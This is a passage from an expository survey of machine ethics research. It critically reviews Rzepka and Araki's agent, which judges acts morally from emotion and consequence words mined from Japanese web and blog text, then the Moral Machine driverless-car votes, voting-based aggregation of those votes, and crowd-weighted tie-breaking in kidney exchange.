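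This version of the program only ranks the emotions. It has no rule for turning "anger 3, sadness 2" into a verdict of "bad" or a number between −5 and 5, so a human reader has to make that judgement. The two-thirds rule belongs to a later version.

### What a hundred queries returned

Komuda and colleagues tested the agent on a hundred phrases. Some came from daily life ("eating a hamburger"), some described things familiar from television ("killing a man"), and others were morally neutral ("earth turns"). The table shows selected results, with the number of words found for the leading emotions and the main consequence where the researchers report one.

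| Phrase | Leading emotions | Emotion words found | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son marrying someone | Joy 88, fondness 8 | 99 | – |
| Has killed mother | Dislike 36, anger 16, shock 13 | 110 | – |
| Someone has killed a man | Fear 32, excitement 16, sadness 15 | 97 | – |
| Killing 3 people | Anger 2, joy 1 | 5 | – |
| Killing a criminal | Joy 8, excitement 8, fear 7 | 39 | Punishment |
| Deceiving somebody | Joy 12, fear 10 | 37 | Forgiven |
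| Being deceived | Joy 25, sadness 17 | 61 | Reprimand |
| Telling a lie | Joy 12, dislike 11, sadness 10 | 61 | Punishment |
| Eating beef | Joy 14, excitement 8, fear 7 | 48 | Punishment |
| Eating pork | Joy 10, excitement 7 | 23 | Agreement |

The result for the wedding is very clear. The results also changed sensibly when the victim of a killing was "mother" instead of "a man", with dislike, anger and shock then making up 59 per cent of the emotion words. But the agent linked deceiving somebody to joy and forgiveness, and eating beef to punishment.

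The researchers suggest that the joy in "killing 3 people" might come from game reviews, in which shooting three enemies is better than shooting two. The excitement in "someone has killed a man" may have a similar source, since people also write about murders in films and novels. The program gives writing about fiction the same weight as accounts of real killings.

Another cause is that the program doesn't identify whose emotion it has found. The researchers knew that an act looks different to the person who does it, the person who suffers it and somebody watching. They proposed to plot these viewpoints on a graph, with good and bad consequences on one axis and pain and pleasure on the other. In the trial they tried to separate them by changing the grammar of the phrase. Of the 40 emotion words found for "to fire somebody", 7 were fear, 6 joy, 6 excitement and 5 relief. Of the 25 found for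 "to be fired", 6 were sadness, 5 fear and 4 joy. The difference is plausible, but the fear around firing somebody could belong to the manager or to the employee. With deception, this uncertainty can reverse the moral meaning of the result. Most people would think worse of a swindler who wrote that he was delighted his trick had worked, but the program counts his delight as joy.

Changing the viewpoint didn't always help, however. Joy still ranked first for "being deceived", the victim's side of deception. The appendix also lists "being tricked", transliterated as the same Japanese phrase, but sadness ranked first for that entry, with 10 words out of 21. Either one of the phrases is a misprint or the same search gave opposite results on two occasions.

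The ranking method probably causes some of the trouble, because people write about some emotions far more often than others, whatever the subject. When Ptaszynski and colleagues labelled the emotions in a huge collection of Japanese blogs in 2012, joy made up 31 per cent of the labels and fear only 6 per cent. Joy ranks first for "telling a lie" with 20 per cent, even though that is below its usual share. For "deceiving somebody", joy is about as common as usual, while fear is more than four times as common. For "killing a criminal", fear is about three times as common as usual. The comparison is rough, since the blogs came from a single service and the agent searched more widely. But it suggests that the agent retrieved better evidence than its rankings show, and that dividing each count by the emotion's usual frequency would have removed some of the most embarrassing results.

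The consequence words also have problems. In the 2012 reprint, 556 of the 561 consequence words for "killing a criminal" concern punishment, and the researchers classify the case as an inconsistency between emotions and ethics. The word "criminal" alone may explain the count, because pages about criminals often mention prison and fines, and the program doesn't check whether the punishment falls on the killer or on the person he killed. Even if the punishment words all referred to the killer, the two lists needn't contradict each other, because people can be glad that a criminal is dead and still expect his killer to go to prison.

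At the other extreme, some consequences rest on very little evidence. The reprint gives "forgiven" as the result of stopping a war, based on one word. A single sentence could also have produced "forgiven" for deception or "punishment" for beef. The Japanese phrase for eating beef literally means "eating a cow", which might have drawn in pages about religious bans. Negation also causes errors, because Rzepka and Araki often entered words as stems to match more text, and a stem such as *homerare* matches both "was praised" and "was not praised". In 2012 they still listed recognizing negation as future work.

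The neutral phrases tested for a borderline between moral and non-moral matters, which the 2009 program had lacked. "Sky is blue" returned plenty of joy but no consequence words, so a lack of consequences could have marked a phrase as non-moral. But "flowers bloom", which is also neutral, returned a reward, so that rule would have misclassified it.

### A trial without judges

Komuda and colleagues conclude that their experiments "prove" that a program can extract proper data from the web and make machines "imitate millions not few". The trial can't support such a strong claim. It shows that the agent can find emotion words near descriptions of acts, and that for some acts the words are the ones a reader would expect. But the researchers did not ask anyone to rate the hundred acts independently, and they decided which results looked promising after seeing them. They attributed the joy in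 "killing 3 people" to novels without a similar check on the joy in "son marrying someone", which could also have come from novels. Nine words about stealing money are also hard to treat as the views of millions of people.

The search procedure was 72 per cent accurate in one earlier test, but that test concerned emotions, not morality. Ptaszynski and colleagues used everyday sentences supplied by volunteers and counted a result as correct if at least one of its emotions matched one that human raters had chosen. A list that began with joy and ended with fear would therefore count as correct for a sentence that the raters linked only to fear.

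In July 2012, the paper on the blog collection gave a higher figure, stating that 86 per cent of the agent's recognitions were correct on more than a hundred "ethically-significant" problems. The paper does not explain who judged the recognitions or by what standard. In the same month, Rzepka and Araki wrote that the consequence lexicon's usefulness was still "mostly theoretical", because nobody outside the project had evaluated the 2010 results.

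## 2012 to 2018: testing the web-mining agent against human ratings

Rzepka and Araki carried out the missing evaluation in the same July 2012 paper. They started with the hundred phrases from the 2010 trial, dropped near-duplicates (killing two, three or four people) and most of the neutral statements, and kept 72 acts, from "eating bread" to "kidnapping a kid". Seven Japanese raters, six men and one woman aged between 22 and 29, scored each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical), with 0 meaning "no ethical valence". They could also mark an act "context dependent". Rzepka and Araki counted an act as bad if its average score was below −2.5, good if it was above +2.5, and ambiguous if it was in between.

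Rzepka and Araki had assumed that most acts would fall between good and bad, because nearly everything depends on context. Only 30.5 per cent did, and the raters held opposite opinions on only a few acts, such as revenge. But the cut-offs are strict. If six raters give an act −3 and the seventh gives it +1, the average is −2.43, so the act counts as ambiguous although six of the seven condemned it. The agent instead labels an act bad when two-thirds of its evidence is negative, so an act could get different labels even if bloggers and raters felt the same way about it.

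The first version tested was the 2010 agent, which used verb endings and Yahoo! Japan searches. It found enough text to judge 72 per cent of the acts (its recall), and 55.1 per cent of its judgements matched the raters'. It therefore agreed with the raters on roughly 40 per cent of the whole list. The 72 and 55.1 per cent figures fit a list of 68 acts, the number in the group's later papers, better than a list of 72. On a list of 68, the agent would have made 49 judgements, 27 of which matched the raters'.

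This version was too slow for a chatbot, so Rzepka and Araki built another that searched a stored collection of Japanese blogs. The blogs contain far less text than the web. Komuda and colleagues tried eleven conditional forms on them, and none matched more than four sentences about stealing something. The blog version therefore left out the conditional endings. It also cut verbs down to their stems, which doubled recall. For example, *taberu* ("to eat") became *tabe*, which also matches other forms of the verb.

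| Version | Words counted | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, every act it could judge | Both lexicons | 55.1% |
| Search engine, only acts the blog version could also judge | Both lexicons | 62.5% |
| Blogs, stemmed verbs | Short emotion lexicon | 77% |
| Blogs, stemmed verbs | Consequence lexicon | 70.3% |
| Blogs, stemmed verbs | Full emotion lexicon | 40.7% |

The fairest comparison is between 62.5 and 77 per cent, because the acts that bloggers often mention were apparently easier for the search-engine version too. The improvement is surprising because in the original 2010 design only the endings connected an emotion to an act, and the blog version did better without them. But Rzepka and Araki changed the text, the search method and apparently the emotion lexicon together, so it is hard to say how much the endings had contributed.

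### Why deleting words helped

Shortening the emotion lexicon made the largest difference. The agent's copy of Nakamura's dictionary had 1,677 expressions, and Rzepka and Araki deleted the old and rare ones, leaving 145. They did this to save time, and the average search with stemmed verbs fell from 40.3 seconds to 7.1. Agreement with the raters also rose, from 40.7 to 77 per cent.

Komuda and colleagues explain that many outdated expressions brought back noise, though they give no examples. This is probably partly because Japanese puts no spaces between words, so a simple search can find a short expression inside an unrelated word. English would have the same problem without spaces. A search for "ire", an old word for anger, would also match "fire", "hired" and "entire". Since bloggers hardly ever write "ire", nearly all of its matches would be false, whereas most matches for "angry" would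 be real. Some of Nakamura's literary expressions may also not carry the same feeling in an everyday blog post.

The full list may also have led the program to judge acts for which it had almost no good evidence. Deleting words would then remove some of the worst judgements, and the two percentages would cover different sets of acts.

### From counts to a verdict

Komuda and colleagues published the full decision rule in 2013. The program counts the words from both lexicons, ranks the three largest categories and applies these conditions:

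1. If it has found fewer than three words, the search has failed and it gives no judgement.
2. If the largest category holds more than 50 per cent of the words, it uses that category alone.
3. If not, but the two largest categories together hold more than 50 per cent, it uses both.
4. If two-thirds of the words in use are positive, the act is good. If two-thirds are negative, the act is bad.
5. Otherwise, the act is ambiguous.

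To illustrate the rule with invented counts, suppose the program finds 40 words for "stealing a car", of which 14 are about penalties, 9 express anger, 6 express joy and 11 are scattered over smaller categories. Penalties make up only 35 per cent, but penalties and anger together make up 57.5 per cent, so the program uses those two. Both are negative, so the verdict is "bad". If the counts for anger and joy were swapped, the program would use the 14 words about penalties and 9 about joy. Only 61 per cent of these are negative, so the verdict would be "ambiguous". The program would ignore the six words for anger because their category came third.

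The paper doesn't make it quite clear what the 50 per cent is a share of. Its text suggests the total for the top three categories, while its flowchart refers to all the consequences found. Which reading is used can change the verdict. In the 2010 trial, the phrase "has killed mother" returned 110 emotion words, including 36 for dislike, 16 for anger and 13 for shock. As a share of the top three, dislike alone passes 50 per cent and the act comes out as bad. As a share of all 110 words, even dislike and anger together reach only 47 per cent, so no category dominates and the act comes out as ambiguous, despite plenty of negative evidence spread over several categories.

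Komuda and colleagues repeated the comparison with 69 acts and nine raters, seven of them men. They report F-scores, which combine precision (the share of the agent's judgements that are right) with recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The blog version had an F-score of 0.520 and the search-engine version 0.502. The scores were close because the blog version made fewer judgements, which offset its much higher precision. If that precision was still about 77 per cent, the blog version's F-score implies a recall of only about 39 per cent.

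They also tried ignoring every sentence that contained a negation, so that the program would not count "don't like" as "like". They dropped this filter because it lost too many correct judgements. They were less worried about low recall than they might have been, because they argue that ignoring an immoral remark is more natural in a conversation than judging a remark wrongly.

### The claim of 77.8 per cent

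In 2014 Rzepka and Araki wrote that their approach had been confirmed as accurate in 77.8 per cent of cases. They credit the figure to another of their 2012 papers, for the Cognitive Science Society, but it is close to the blog version's 77 per cent, so it probably comes from the same test or a similar one. If so, it excludes every act for which the program found too little text. An agent that answers for 39 per cent of acts and is right on 78 per cent of those is right on about 30 per cent of the full list.

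The tests also had no baseline to show what a program could score without reading any blogs. A program that called every act bad would be right about every act the raters condemned, but Rzepka and Araki don't report how many there were. Since about 70 per cent of the acts were clearly good or clearly bad, the more common of those two labels must have covered at least 35 per cent of the list. It may have covered much more, because many of the acts came from applied ethics textbooks. The search-engine version's score of 55.1 per cent might therefore be no better than giving the same answer every time, though 77 per cent would be harder to reach that way.

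Ratings from seven people in their twenties are also weak evidence of what the average Japanese person thinks. The list included having an abortion and forcing somebody to have one, and only one of the people who rated those acts was a woman.

Rzepka and Araki kept the 145 expressions because they were common, and do not describe choosing them by their results on particular acts. But they compared several settings on a single list of acts and had no second list on which to check the best one, so the 77 per cent is probably a little too high. This problem became more serious in their next round of tests.

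### 2015: fewer opposite verdicts

Stemming the verbs had raised recall, but it had also produced more explicit errors, in which the agent calls an act good and the raters call it bad, or the reverse. Rzepka and Araki (2015), in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*, set out to reduce them. They kept the blog collection, which has 5.5 billion words, and brought back the conditional forms, using fifteen this time. They also made the program more careful about the sentences it found:

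- It counts a word only if the word comes after the act. "He was unhappy for a long time, but after he married a nice girl his life changed for the better" no longer counts against marriage.
- It ignores a sentence if the negation is in the same chunk of meaning as the emotional word. This is narrower than the filter that failed in 2013.
- It counts identical sentences from a blog only once.

They also wanted more acts. Two male students, both 23, wrote new ones and rated each other's, which gave sets of 68, 127 and 207 acts. The human standard for each new act is therefore one person's opinion. The students had seen the old list and tended to imitate it, so "driving a car" and "eating a cow" led to "eating a car", which bloggers rarely write about.

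Rzepka and Araki had also learned more about why the ratings varied. For "driving a car", some raters thought of getting to work and enjoying themselves, while others thought of accidents. Some marked eating pork as ambiguous because other people object to it. So the researchers gave the agent half a point for a near miss, such as "ambiguous" for an act that the raters called bad. This is reasonable, but it strongly favours a program that often answers "ambiguous". If 30.5 per cent of acts are ambiguous, as in 2012, a program that always gave that answer would score about 65 per cent without ever making an explicit error.

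The same issue affects the choice of ambiguity threshold. Rzepka and Araki tried four alternatives to the original range of one-third to two-thirds, from 49–51 per cent, which allows almost no ambiguity, to 20–80 per cent. The 40–60 per cent range gave the best precision, though they did not consider the differences very significant. Wider ranges reduced explicit errors because they label more verdicts "ambiguous".

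The final comparison used the original 68 acts and the original threshold. The new system's F-score was slightly lower than the old one's, at 0.445 against 0.467, but explicit errors fell from six to two, neither of which the old system had made.

This is progress, but Rzepka and Araki tested the new system on the same 68 acts as before. They had first changed the lexicon, removing some Chinese characters that caused problems in the earlier test and adding keywords such as "being killed". The result shows that they could fix errors they already knew about. The two new errors are probably a better guide to how well the agent would judge unfamiliar acts.

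One was "preventing conception". Most of the bloggers who described its consequences were writing about how their pets had reacted, and the program couldn't distinguish pets from women. The other was "preventing a war", for which the program found few examples. One example was a sentence saying that to prevent wars, it is not enough to tell our children that war is a misery and a tragedy. The program counted "misery" and "tragedy" as results of preventing a war and based its verdict on those two words. The conditional form in that sentence, *tame*, can also mean "in order to", as it did here, so the sentence wasn't describing consequences.

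Rzepka and Araki wanted to deal with such cases by identifying who performs an act and who is affected by it, and by skipping sentences that contain quotations. Neither error is evidence that the bloggers had bad morals. The correct verdicts are not strong evidence of good morals either, because so few sentences can decide a verdict. The researchers nevertheless concluded that most of the people whose stories they had collected seem to show "healthy common sense".

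### A toy, a conscience and a therapist

Komuda and colleagues planned three stages for the agent. The first was an artificial moral adviser, which would suggest that the user reconsider an act without judging the act good or wrong. The second was a conscience, which would also examine people's reactions after an act and record the act as a success or a failure. The last was a full moral agent. In 2014 Rzepka and Araki gave the adviser's role to their talking toy for children, which could now also tell parents about possible problems. A year later they suggested adding the system to phones or glasses to warn users of cognitive biases.

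Rzepka and Araki's most ambitious proposal was a machine therapist, described in *Eliza fifty years later* (2015). They argue that a machine able to analyse thousands of people's experiences would be more convincing to a patient than one that reacts to single keywords, as the chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. It would look up how patients typically feel when certain events happen, and what tends to come before and after. They also wanted a top-down calculation of utility to make sure that the outcome is best for the particular user, whose needs may differ from the crowd's average.

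A fair number of mistakes are acceptable in an adviser that only asks people to think again, but far fewer are acceptable in a therapist. For example, the 2015 agent would have answered a patient's question about contraception using the views of pet owners.

### 2017: the best of 330 combinations

In *What People Say?*, Rzepka and Araki (2017) presented the method as a form of casuistry, which means drawing rules from particular cases and applying them to new ones. They also gave a better argument for mining text, which is that the web is full of people reacting to what others have done. Other researchers hoped that machines could learn human values by watching what people do, but people often break their own rules. A machine that watched a group of bullies having fun might conclude that bullying is good. It would do better to learn from reactions such as the victim's tears or a bystander's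 anger.

The experiment used the same 68 acts and seven raters. Rzepka and Araki combined six collections of text with five lexicons and eleven majority thresholds between 51 and 99 per cent, giving 330 combinations. The best combination, which used Google's collection of short word sequences and a lexicon of both emotional and social consequences, agreed with the raters in 85.71 per cent of cases. Random web pages reached 79.16 per cent, blogs 69.44, tweets 68.96 and old literature 66.66. All the collections together reached 70.45 per cent, so adding more text did not necessarily help. The researchers blamed noise, especially the hearts, stars and emoticons that Japanese bloggers like to use.

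They add that the same strict scoring had never given more than 60 per cent in their previous experiments. This seems inconsistent with the 77.8 per cent they claimed in 2014, though they may be referring only to the 2015 versions.

The number of acts behind some of these figures can be roughly worked out. With a list of 68 acts, 70.45 per cent can only be 31 right out of 44, and 69.44 per cent can only be 25 out of 36. The winning figure is six-sevenths, so the agent must have judged a multiple of seven acts. If it judged 28, an agent with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would get at least 24 right about one time in twenty by luck. The 330 combinations overlap a great deal, so they are not 330 separate chances, but luck could still explain much of the gap between the winner and the rest. Testing the winning combination on a fresh list of acts would have settled whether it did.

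Even the best text, Google's sequences, misled the agent systematically because the sequences were too short to include negation, which Japanese puts at the end of a sentence. The agent therefore judged "killing a dolphin" to be good. It misjudged "drinking alcohol" most often, and Rzepka and Araki wondered whether the raters had been right to call drinking good without thinking of the bad consequences. Their doubt may be justified, but if researchers can overrule the raters, agreement with the raters is no longer a measure of success.

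### Checking the crowd against other sources

By 2017 Rzepka and Araki were also more critical of "Mr. Internet", the average web user they had described in 2005. If he averaged opinions blindly, he would believe that sugar makes children hyperactive and that going out with wet hair causes colds. He also ignored people's reasons. By 2015 their idea of checking the crowd against research papers had become a "doubt mechanism" that would also use legal documents and blogs in other languages.

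Scientific papers would help correct mistaken beliefs about sugar and wet hair. They would help less with the errors the tests found, which came mostly from the agent misreading sentences rather than from bloggers being wrong. Legal documents can show that an act is illegal, but that doesn't settle the case of stealing a car to get to the hospital, which is hard because everyone already knows that theft is illegal.

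Comparing judgements across languages is a more promising check, since it could show which ones are merely local. But the program then needs a rule for combining crowds of different sizes. Rzepka and Araki wanted to balance the languages so that the reactions in one would not dominate just because it had more text. This is sensible, but it means that writers no longer count equally, and the researchers have to decide how much weight each culture gets.

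By June 2018, Rzepka, Li and Araki had extended the system, which had previously worked only in Japanese, to English and Chinese. In *First Trials with Culture-Dependent Moral Commonsense Acquisition* (2018), they called the tests preliminary and invited other researchers in Japan to discuss the values, such as tolerance, that a machine with human-level intelligence should adopt.

Researchers have since studied cultural differences in language models instead of search results. *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change* (2024) examines how well Japanese models understand commonsense morality in Japan after further training (fine-tuning) on data in several languages. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave models moral questionnaires and found that they fail to represent the moral frameworks of different cultures, despite their command of language.

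## 2016 to 2020: votes on set dilemmas in place of mined text

In June 2016, while Rzepka and Araki were still counting emotional words in Japanese text, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website that asked visitors what a machine should do in a dilemma. Asking people directly avoids most of the errors that the web-mining agents made. Because each answer is a click, a program can't miss a negation or mistake the subject. If a dilemma has too few answers, the researchers can show it to more people. They can also change one detail of a case and see whether the answers change, as Komuda and colleagues had wanted to do with their twelve situations. However, people can answer only the questions that the researchers think of, in the form that the researchers choose.

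### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results from the Moral Machine website. Each visitor sees a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a set of twenty that includes a pregnant woman, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

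A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve test six contrasts twice each: men and women, young and old, fit and large, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The site also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas.

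The random variation lets the researchers separate the effect of one feature from the others. For age, they calculate

effect of age = P(young characters survive) − P(old characters survive),

averaged over all the other details. The result was 0.49. When a young group faces an old one, exactly one of them survives, so a gap of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young about three times out of four. The figure does not show whether three-quarters of visitors always spared the young or whether everybody did so three-quarters of the time.

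By December 2017 the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were most likely to spare a baby, a girl, a boy or a pregnant woman, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog. They also favoured women, athletes and executives, but less strongly. They only weakly preferred staying on course and sparing pedestrians over passengers.

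### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues gave each of 130 countries a score on all nine preferences and grouped the countries with similar scores. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and several mainly Muslim countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

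The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Voters in the Southern cluster also strongly favoured women and fit people, and cared less than the others about sparing humans over pets. Some differences followed social conditions. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters, and visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. These patterns make the votes more credible as descriptive ethics, since random clicking would not produce them, but harder to use as a standard, because an unequal society may have taught its members to value the rich more.

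Visitors were not a representative sample. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and women made up 27 per cent of those whose details the researchers had. Participation ranged from 101 people in one of the 130 countries to 448,125 in another, so the worldwide averages mostly reflect places where the site was popular. Awad and colleagues reply that the clusters match cultural groupings known from other surveys. When they reweighted the American answers to match the national population, only one of the smallest effects, the preference between passengers and pedestrians, changed its direction or rank.

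### Turning votes into a decision

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used the votes to build a program that could choose for the car. Some of them had also built the Moral Machine to understand how people decide, and they realised that the same data could be used to automate decisions. They argue that because ethicists have not agreed on principles, a machine that has to act needs an approximation that society can agree on. They also cite the claim that pooled judgement may be morally better than any individual's. Their program is a last resort for crashes that the car cannot technically avoid and that the law does not settle.

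The method has four steps:

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. The dataset had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.
2. Fit a model of each voter's preferences.
3. Average the models into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the outcome that the averaged model scores highest.

The program describes each outcome *x* by 23 numbers, which include a count of each type of character and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each voter has a list of weights, β, one for each number. The utility of an outcome to that voter is

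U(x) = β·x + noise,

where β·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The noise is random, with a mean of zero and a variance of one-half, and allows for the fact that people don't always answer consistently. The probability that a voter prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 84 per cent and 2 gives 98 per cent. Step 2 finds the weights that make a voter's actual choices most probable. Step 3 adds up everybody's weights and divides by the number of voters. This happens in advance, because a car with a split second to decide can't consult 1.3 million models.

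### Three voters and one crash

To see what averaging does, suppose there are only two features, the number of people spared and whether they are crossing legally. Option A spares two jaywalkers, and option B spares one person crossing legally.

| | Weight per person spared | Weight for legal crossing | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 84% |
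| Voter 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Voter 3 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 | under 1% |
| Averaged model | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 38% |

Two of the three voters favour A, but the car chooses B. The third voter prefers B by 2.9 points, which outweighs the one-point preferences of the other two.

The model can let a minority outweigh a majority, but it doesn't measure how much anyone cares. It assumes the noise is the same size for everybody, so a voter gets large weights by answering consistently. Someone who clicks quickly and always spares the legal pedestrian counts for more than someone who agonises over each case and sometimes changes her mind. This undercuts the reason some people would have for welcoming the result, which is that a nearly indifferent majority should perhaps give way to a minority that cares a great deal.

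Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If voter 1 overstated how much numbers mattered to him, raising his first weight from 1.6 to 3.1, the averaged model would score A at 3.2 and B at 3.0, and his preferred option, A, would win. One voter among 1.3 million can't do this, but an organised group might. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) draws on research about strategic voting, including in systems that average votes. Even if everyone answers honestly, when 60 per cent of voters share one set of weights and 40 per cent share another, the minority wins a disputed case only if its preference is more than one and a half times as strong as the majority's.

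### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues tested their averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas by comparing its choice with the winner of a simulated election. The individual models from step 2 voted by Borda count, in which an option earns more points the higher a voter ranks it. They report that the averaged model's choice matched the winner 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. The three-voter crash would count as an error, since the individual models prefer A by 56 to 44 per cent.

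So the figures show that averaging the models loses little, but not that the models describe real people. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check this, because they didn't know what the 1.3 million voters would have chosen together. There is reason to doubt the models' accuracy, because 14 answers are too few to determine 23 weights, so very different sets of weights would usually fit one person's answers equally well. In a test with artificial voters and only ten features, models fitted to 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4 per cent.

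They reply that much of the noise in individual models should cancel out in the average. They also point to later work on the Moral Machine data by Kim and colleagues, who predicted choices better by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help to estimate everybody else's. In a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, many voters answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted choices with about 90 per cent accuracy. These are good answers to the shortage of data, but they don't help with errors that voters share, such as a bias caused by the questions.

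### What swap-dominance guarantees

Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so a designer would normally have to pick a rule and defend it. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice hardly matters in their system. Their proof uses a relation they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. With three options, for example, at least as many people must rank them A, C, B as B, C, A.

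In the averaged model, the option with the highest score swap-dominates all the others. It follows that this option will win, or at least tie, under any voting rule that meets three conditions:

- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats all options alike.
- It never hurts an option when a voter moves that option up.

Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and plurality voting, in which the option with the most first-place votes wins. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that under the Borda count, removing losing options does not change the winner. Without this property, a car could make inconsistent choices as its options changed.

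The guarantee covers only the imaginary crowd that the averaged model describes. In the crash example, 62 per cent of that crowd prefer B, so every ordinary voting rule gives B, but a majority vote among the three actual voters gives A. Under the theorem, the result doesn't depend on which ordinary voting rule is used, but the averaging in step 3 can still change it.

Averaging everyone into one model also erases the differences between the three clusters of countries. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest representing the voters with a mixture of several models, but their proof would not apply to a mixture, and somebody would have to decide how to combine the models.

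### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Rachel Freedman and colleagues used votes more cautiously in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Some people who need a kidney have a willing donor who isn't compatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors, and a program searches for the set of trades that gives the most patients a transplant. Often several sets tie for the most transplants, and the program's choice among them depends on incidental technical details. Freedman and colleagues used votes only to break these ties.

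They first asked a hundred crowdworkers to each name four things that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most common thing to consider, with 80 mentions, though the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 and general health 44. The next category, whether the patient had dependents, had only 18, so the researchers kept the first three. Asking the crowd which features should count answers part of a complaint about the Moral Machine, whose designers decided for themselves that visitors would see gender and social status.

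Another 289 crowdworkers then chose between every possible pair of eight imaginary patients, making 8,092 choices in all. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each type of patient a score *p* such that

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | Healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
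| 30 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The adapted program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches the solutions of that size for the one with the highest total score, so favouring a preferred patient never reduces the number of transplants in that round.

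Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores measure how often people prefer a patient, not how much benefit a transplant brings. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's transplant brings nine times the benefit. To test a similar worry, Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, and the results barely changed. When votes only break ties, the order of the patients matters far more than the size of the gaps between their scores.

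But even tie-breaking had large effects. In simulations of five years of matching, both the ordinary and the adapted program matched about 62 per cent of pairs. The ordinary program treated all eight patient types alike, while the adapted one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Under the new rule, an elderly heavy drinker with type O blood could lose his chance of a kidney.

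Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say that doctors, patients, donors and others would need to take part, and that the best mix of people is unclear. Later researchers have continued this work. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) examines how people's preferences differ, using data on human choices from the moral AI team at Duke University, where several of Freedman's co-authors worked. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) examines the stability of preferences, which matters because a patient may wait for years under weights that the crowd would no longer choose.

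### The missing third option

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed rules for the same kind of crash. Awad and colleagues report that the rules, like the voters, put human life above animal life. The rules left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But they prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences on the website.

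Awad and colleagues do not conclude that the commission should defer to public preferences. They write that these need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society wants. But they say officials who decide not to favour children should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car kills a child. This is a sensible use of descriptive evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with another passage, where they welcome the chance to decide as a community what is right and then make machines follow the community's preferences "unerringly".

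The conflict with the German rules may also come partly from how the website asked its questions. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that visitors had no way to say that the car should ignore age or gender. They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in Britain and the United States, in samples designed to resemble the two populations. Half had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. This is good evidence that self-selection did not produce the original results, at least in those two countries. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so on every question except whether to save more lives or fewer. On gender, 87.7 per cent of those forced to choose saved women, while 97.9 per cent of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

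In their reply, the Moral Machine team noted that only the third option lacked the word "kill". A car that treats children and the elderly equally could also be described as killing them indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a version in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. With that wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore status.

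The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, had set a slider for each preference and could choose equality by setting it to the middle. For gender and fitness, the middle was the most common position. For status, visitors had favoured the rich in the dilemmas but favoured equality on the sliders. They still wanted to spare the young. The slider results may be somewhat biased towards visitors' earlier choices, because each slider started near an estimate of those choices and people often leave a slider close to where they find it.

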